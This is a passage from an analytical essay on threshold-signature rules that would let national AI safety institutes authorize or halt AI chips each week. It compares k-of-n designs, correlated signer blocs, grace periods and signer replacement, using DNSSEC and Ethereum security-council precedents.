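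where *j* is the number of refusals and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signers from *n*. Under 3-of-3 the formula shrinks to 1 − (1 − *r*)³.

The table rests on two assumptions that nobody has measured. In a real emergency, each institute refuses to sign with probability 0.3, and those that do sign have missed the danger or given in to pressure. In an ordinary week, each institute accidentally misses the deadline 1% of the time.

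| Rule | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Probability of a stop in a real emergency | Chance of at least one unwanted stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.5% |
| 7-of-10 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.01% |
| 8-of-10 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.6% |
| 9-of-10 | 2 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 10-of-10 | 1 | 0.97 | 99.5% |

Buterin's 3-of-3 rule works well in an emergency, but it would probably halt the world's AI computing by accident within a year. A 7-of-10 rule almost never stops the chips by accident, but it fails to stop them in about two out of three emergencies. On these numbers, 8-of-10 is the best compromise, since it stops the chips nearly as often as 3-of-3 in an emergency and very rarely by accident.

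*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report from the American centre's parent agency, warns against assuming that a higher threshold always means more security. If all three holders of a shared key must sign, the key is harder to steal, but any one of them can block the signature.

Adding signers helps only if each is likely enough to refuse when it should. Under a rule that requires 70% of signatures, the chips stop when more than 30% of signers refuse. If each signer independently refuses with probability 0.4, the chance of a stop rises from 0.62 with ten signers to more than 0.95 with a hundred. If each refuses with probability 0.2, the chance falls from 0.12 to less than 0.01.

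A soft pause also has to last. Suppose each refusing institute has a 2% chance of giving in each week and never refuses again once it does. Under 3-of-3, a lone refuser has a 35% chance of holding out for a year. Under 8-of-10, a pause that begins with exactly three refusals ends when any one of them gives in, so it has only a 4% chance of lasting a year. If all ten refuse at the start, the chance is 74%. Sustaining a pause under 8-of-10 therefore takes broad agreement, while under 3-of-3 it can depend on one director who keeps refusing.

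### Signers that follow one capital

These figures assume that the signers decide independently. If two of the signers under 3-of-3 follow the same government, the three make only two independent decisions, and the probability of a stop in an emergency falls from 0.66 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If all three follow it, the probability falls to 0.30, the same as for one signer.

When *k* of *n* signers must sign, a bloc of *b* signers can stop the chips by itself if *b* is at least *n* − *k* + 1, and can keep them running by itself if *b* is at least *k*. Under a 7-of-10 rule, four signers are enough to stop the chips and seven are enough to keep them on.

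The Network contains plausible blocs of four and seven. Four members, the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, are in the Five Eyes. The US also has defence treaties with Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Japan and South Korea, which makes a bloc of seven. Under 7-of-10, the other three members, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, can't stop a chip even if they all refuse to sign.

It would be unwise to count the seven governments' votes as independent judgements. Several of these countries depend on the same supplier for chips and models, and the American request that companies withhold models from UK AISI shows how Washington would apply pressure. Still, the seven would not always vote alike, and France in particular has often disagreed with Washington.

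If the four Five Eyes signers decide as one and still refuse with probability 0.3, the chance of a stop under 7-of-10 barely changes, at 0.35, but it now depends mostly on their joint decision. If Washington decides to sign and the other three follow, a stop requires four of the remaining six to refuse, and its probability drops to 0.07. Under 3-of-3 with one captured signer, the probability of a stop is still 0.51.

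A signature threshold can deny a bloc both the power to approve alone and the power to block only if the bloc is smaller than half the group. With *n* signers and *k* required signatures, a bloc of *b* signers can't approve alone if *b* ≤ *k* − 1, and can't block if *b* ≤ *n* − *k*. Adding the two conditions gives 2*b* + 1 ≤ *n*. A group facing a bloc of seven would therefore need at least 15 signers, and the Network has ten.

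If the group can't deny both powers, it has to decide which is more dangerous. Buterin's scheme is meant to make a halt possible, which favours a threshold of at least eight, so that the seven can't keep the chips on by themselves. The drawback is that the four Five Eyes institutes could still stop everybody's chips, a power Washington already largely has over the chips its companies sell.

Ethereum's engineers have arrived at similar rules for their signing groups. Networks built on top of Ethereum often have a security council, a group of people who jointly hold the keys needed to override faulty software. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) models these councils with the same binomial formula. He gives each member an independent 10% chance of breaking, so the chance that at least four of seven break is about 0.27%. He warns that the independence assumption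 is very imperfect because members have "common mode failures". They might collude, or the same attacker might coerce or hack them all.

His partial remedy is a rule that enough members to block a decision must come from outside the main organisation. Base's Security Council, which approves changes to the blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, follows this rule and also requires at least 75% of its members to approve. With ten signers, that means eight approvals, so three refusals would stop the chips. The Network has exactly three members without an American defence treaty, so it would meet the Ethereum standard at 8-of-10 but not at 7-of-10, where blocking would take four refusals.

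Passing by the narrowest margin is not very reassuring, because all three would have to refuse. The probability of that is 0.3³, or about 0.03, and one of the three, Kenya, has no institute.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, from a group that rates the security of these networks, goes further and counts several keys held by one entity as one. Applied strictly, this rule would reduce the ten signers to seven if the Five Eyes moved together, and to four if all seven treaty allies did. Governments would not agree on which signers to count as one, but the exercise is still worth doing privately before anyone chooses a threshold.

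### Accidents that hit everyone at once

Links between signers matter even more for accidents. The 0.01% figure for 7-of-10 assumes that power cuts at different institutes are independent. If four institutes instead keep their keys with the same supplier, and that supplier fails for a week once every ten years on average, the chance of an unwanted stop in a year rises to about 10%, even though each institute is as reliable as before.

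The internet has already had a shock of this kind. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, keeps the master key for the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* explains that staff need three of seven smart cards to activate a device that holds the key. Volunteers from around the world control access to the cards, and they normally fly to one of two US sites four times a year.

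In February 2020 the lock on a safe jammed the day before a key signing ceremony, and workers needed about 20 hours to drill it open. The pandemic then closed borders. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the volunteers were spread around the world to reduce risk in normal times, but this now made the ceremony hard to hold. The organisers planned to try first for a global quorum, then for a quorum of volunteers based in the US, and finally for a ceremony with staff alone (Kisteleki 2020, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*).

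The outcome was close to the last option. Davies, who runs the service, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that four volunteers handed their credentials to staff and took part by video. He also asks whether both sites should still be in the US. Within about two months, an arrangement that spread trust around the world had shrunk to one American office, with everybody's consent and for good reasons. Emergency rules for AI chips could easily have the same effect, probably leaving control with an office run by Washington or London.

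Some links between signers are useful, because institutes that share good evidence will tend to refuse together when they should. Suppose each institute refuses with probability 0.55 in the half of emergencies that are visible and 0.05 in the half that are hidden, so the average is still 0.3. Under 7-of-10, the chance of a stop rises from 0.35 to 0.45, because enough institutes now refuse at once when the danger is visible. Under 3-of-3, it falls from 0.66 to 0.53, because more of the refusals happen in the same weeks, when one would have been enough. The two rules are therefore much closer than the first table suggests.

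### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

The binomial formula comes from engineering, where components fail by chance. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) says that a probabilistic model of failures makes it possible to calculate how many machines to use. When a motivated attacker causes the failures, asking how likely they are makes no sense without an economic model of what an attack costs. Governments are motivated attackers, since a minister will pressure an institute when a refusal would hurt most. So *r* depends on the stakes, and also on *k*, because a government that needs only one more signer will concentrate on the weakest.

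Cryptographers also know what a correct output is. In many applications, as Brandão and colleagues note, the user can check a signature and discard a bad one. But if an institute signs a weekly authorization it should have refused, the chip accepts it because the signature is valid. Judging whether the authorization was wrong requires evidence about AI, which the signers disagree about.

Engineers can also restore a compromised machine to a clean state or replace it. Replacing an institute means appointing a new director or creating a new body, which a hostile government would want too. A single attacker may pose as many members of a group, which is called a Sybil attack, and states could legally do something similar. If every national institute received a key, the EU's 27 member states could each found one, and a threshold set for ten signers would no longer require the same share of signers.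 A treaty would have to fix the number of signers, or at least cap the number from any region.

### Designs compared

The numbers below use the same assumptions as before, with independent signers except where noted. In the fifth column, the US and its six treaty allies are assumed to always sign, whatever their institutes find.

| Design | Example rule | Stop in an emergency | Unwanted stop in a year | If the seven allies always sign | Failure it guards against |
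|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three institutes | US, Britain and Singapore, 3-of-3 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.30 | Two signers overriding a third |
| Ten institutes | 8-of-10 | 0.62 | 0.6% | 0.03 | Accidents and lone refusals |
| Quota by region | At least one signature each from the Americas, Europe, Asia-Pacific and Africa | 0.39 | 41% | 0.30 | Some regions overriding another |
| Institutes and outsiders | 8-of-10 institutes, and 5-of-7 on a non-government panel | 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.37 | Governments giving way together |
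| Institutes advise | Three other bodies, 3-of-3, all following one joint report | 0.30 | 79% | 0 if the allies control the report | Pressure on testers to sign |

The regional quota is easy to build. Brandão and colleagues describe a signature that is valid only if someone from each of three groups has signed, and the chip could check for four groups in the same way. But the quota gives the most power to the region with the fewest signers. Kenya, the only African member, could stop the chips alone, and its missed deadlines produce nearly all of the 41%. Europe could stop them only if Britain, France and the Commission all refused. Two or three more African signers would fix most of this. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia would represent Asia under the quota, which would do little to persuade Beijing.

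The design with an outside panel performs best in an emergency, and it is the only one whose chance of a stop stays above a third when the allies act together. The panel's members would be individuals, perhaps scientists and retired judges. The panel would itself be a threshold group, so the chips would keep running if one member fell ill.

The internet's key holders offer a precedent for choosing signers. IANA's original call for volunteers, *Launch TCR Selection*, excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, the company VeriSign or the US Department of Commerce, which houses the American centre. The current rule, in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, no longer lists the department among its exclusions.

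An outsider can still be a proxy for someone else, and identity checks cannot show whether this is so, according to *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a review of another Ethereum network's council. The figure of 0.75 also assumes that panel members judge as well as institutes do, though even institutes struggle to get the evidence. If the panel only read the institutes' reports, its decisions would no longer be independent and the benefit would shrink.

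Using the institutes as advisers makes the same weakness worse, because three signers who all follow one report make a single decision. Separate reports from several institutes would restore some independence, as long as the signers didn't wait for all the institutes to agree.

### Grace periods

A missed deadline would do less harm if chips could run for a while on an old authorization. With one extra week, chips under 3-of-3 would stop by accident only after two incomplete weeks in a row, which would cut the chance of an accidental stop in a year from 79% to about 4%. This assumes that misses in consecutive weeks are independent, which they would not be if a fire or a strike caused them.

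But the grace period delays the effect of a deliberate refusal to sign as much as that of an accidental failure to sign. In the Hugging Face case, a refusal on Friday 10 July would have taken effect on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. A signed "stop now" message wouldn't solve the problem, since an operator who wants to keep computing could withhold it from the machines.

In 2020, ICANN signed nine months of material in advance instead of the usual three so that it could skip the rest of the year's ceremonies. Doing the same here would be much worse, because institutes that signed nine months of authorizations before a crisis would give up their power to refuse for that long. A treaty should forbid signing more than a week or so ahead, even during a pandemic.

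A chip that slowed down would be a better compromise. After a missed signature, it could run at, say, 10% of its normal speed for a week and then stop. A refusal to sign would immediately cut computing by 90%, the bottom of Buterin's range, while an institute that had lost its internet connection could sign a day late and restore full speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly describes licences that allow a fixed number of operations. Both versions need a trustworthy meter on the chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such meters among the mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form regulators could rely on.

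For Ethereum's councils, Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by a week or two, so that the others have time to act. The chip equivalent would let one institute cause a one-week halt and require several to extend it. This is attractive when a danger is moving fast, but an institute could cause a halt just by failing to sign, while an Ethereum council member has to act to cause a delay. If ten signers each missed 1% of weeks, the world would lose about five weeks of computing a year.

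### Replacing a signer

Losing a key would be far more serious than missing a week. Under 3-of-3, if an institute's key is destroyed, or a government abolishes the institute without naming a successor, no valid authorization can ever be issued again. The chips would need some way to accept a new signer without the old one's help, but two signers could then use it to replace a third that refused to sign. Delaying the new key by two years would protect the longest pause Buterin has in mind, but after a genuine loss the world would be without the chips for those two years.

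Larger groups mostly avoid this dilemma. Under 8-of-10, the chips keep running if two keys are lost. The signers can also hold shares of a single key. Brandão and colleagues explain that the holders can then issue new shares to a different set of members, with a different threshold, without assembling the key, so the chips would need no update. Under 8-of-10 this takes eight holders, so if three refuse to sign, the other seven can't replace them. The drawback of shares is that the signature doesn't reveal who took part. Separate keys do, which suits a public body better, but changing them means changing the chips.

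Removing absent signers also changes how many refusals it takes to block approval. If two of ten signers are removed and eight signatures are still required, the rule becomes 8-of-8, and one refusal blocks approval.

Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) describes how another Ethereum network has handled absent signers. Optimism first removed members who didn't regularly prove that they still had their keys. That annoyed backup signers, and a hostile member could pass the check while refusing to sign anything useful. The new version challenges the whole group to respond within a set time, and hands control to a fallback owner if it can't. For AI chips, an automatic transfer after a period of silence would defeat a soft pause, because a soft pause looks the same as a long silence. Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions* restricts the older removal rule to members who have lost their keys or gone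 inactive.

Under an early version of the charter, if membership fell below eight, Optimism would remove every signer and make its own foundation the only one as a fallback. Optimism's engineers acknowledge that nothing stronger can back up the last fallback, and suggest that two well-guarded groups with no members in common could back each other up. For the institutes, the outside panel might serve as the backup, with power to appoint new signers but not to authorize chips.

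Governments could also try to replace a troublesome institute long before any emergency. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets an order for retiring the internet's key holders, starting with the longest-serving. A similar rotation would make it harder to replace an institute because of how it voted, and a treaty could freeze the membership during a pause.

### Reasons in public

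The signers should also tell people whether a missing signature is a refusal or an accident. Each institute could hold a second key, which has no effect on the chips, and use it to sign a short weekly statement that it has signed, has refused or is having technical trouble. A statement of refusal would name the agreed warning sign and summarise the evidence within a few days, with secret details going to the other signers.

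The timing of the institutes' statements affects how independent their ten judgements are. If one respected institute announces on Wednesday that it will sign, the others have an excuse to follow. Auctions avoid this problem with sealed bids. Brandão and colleagues describe a method in which every bidder publishes a coded commitment that hides the bid but can't be changed, and then all of them reveal their bids. The institutes could exchange evidence until Thursday, commit to their decisions on Friday morning and reveal them together at noon. After seeing the others' decisions, an institute could still change its own before Sunday midnight, but it would have to say why.
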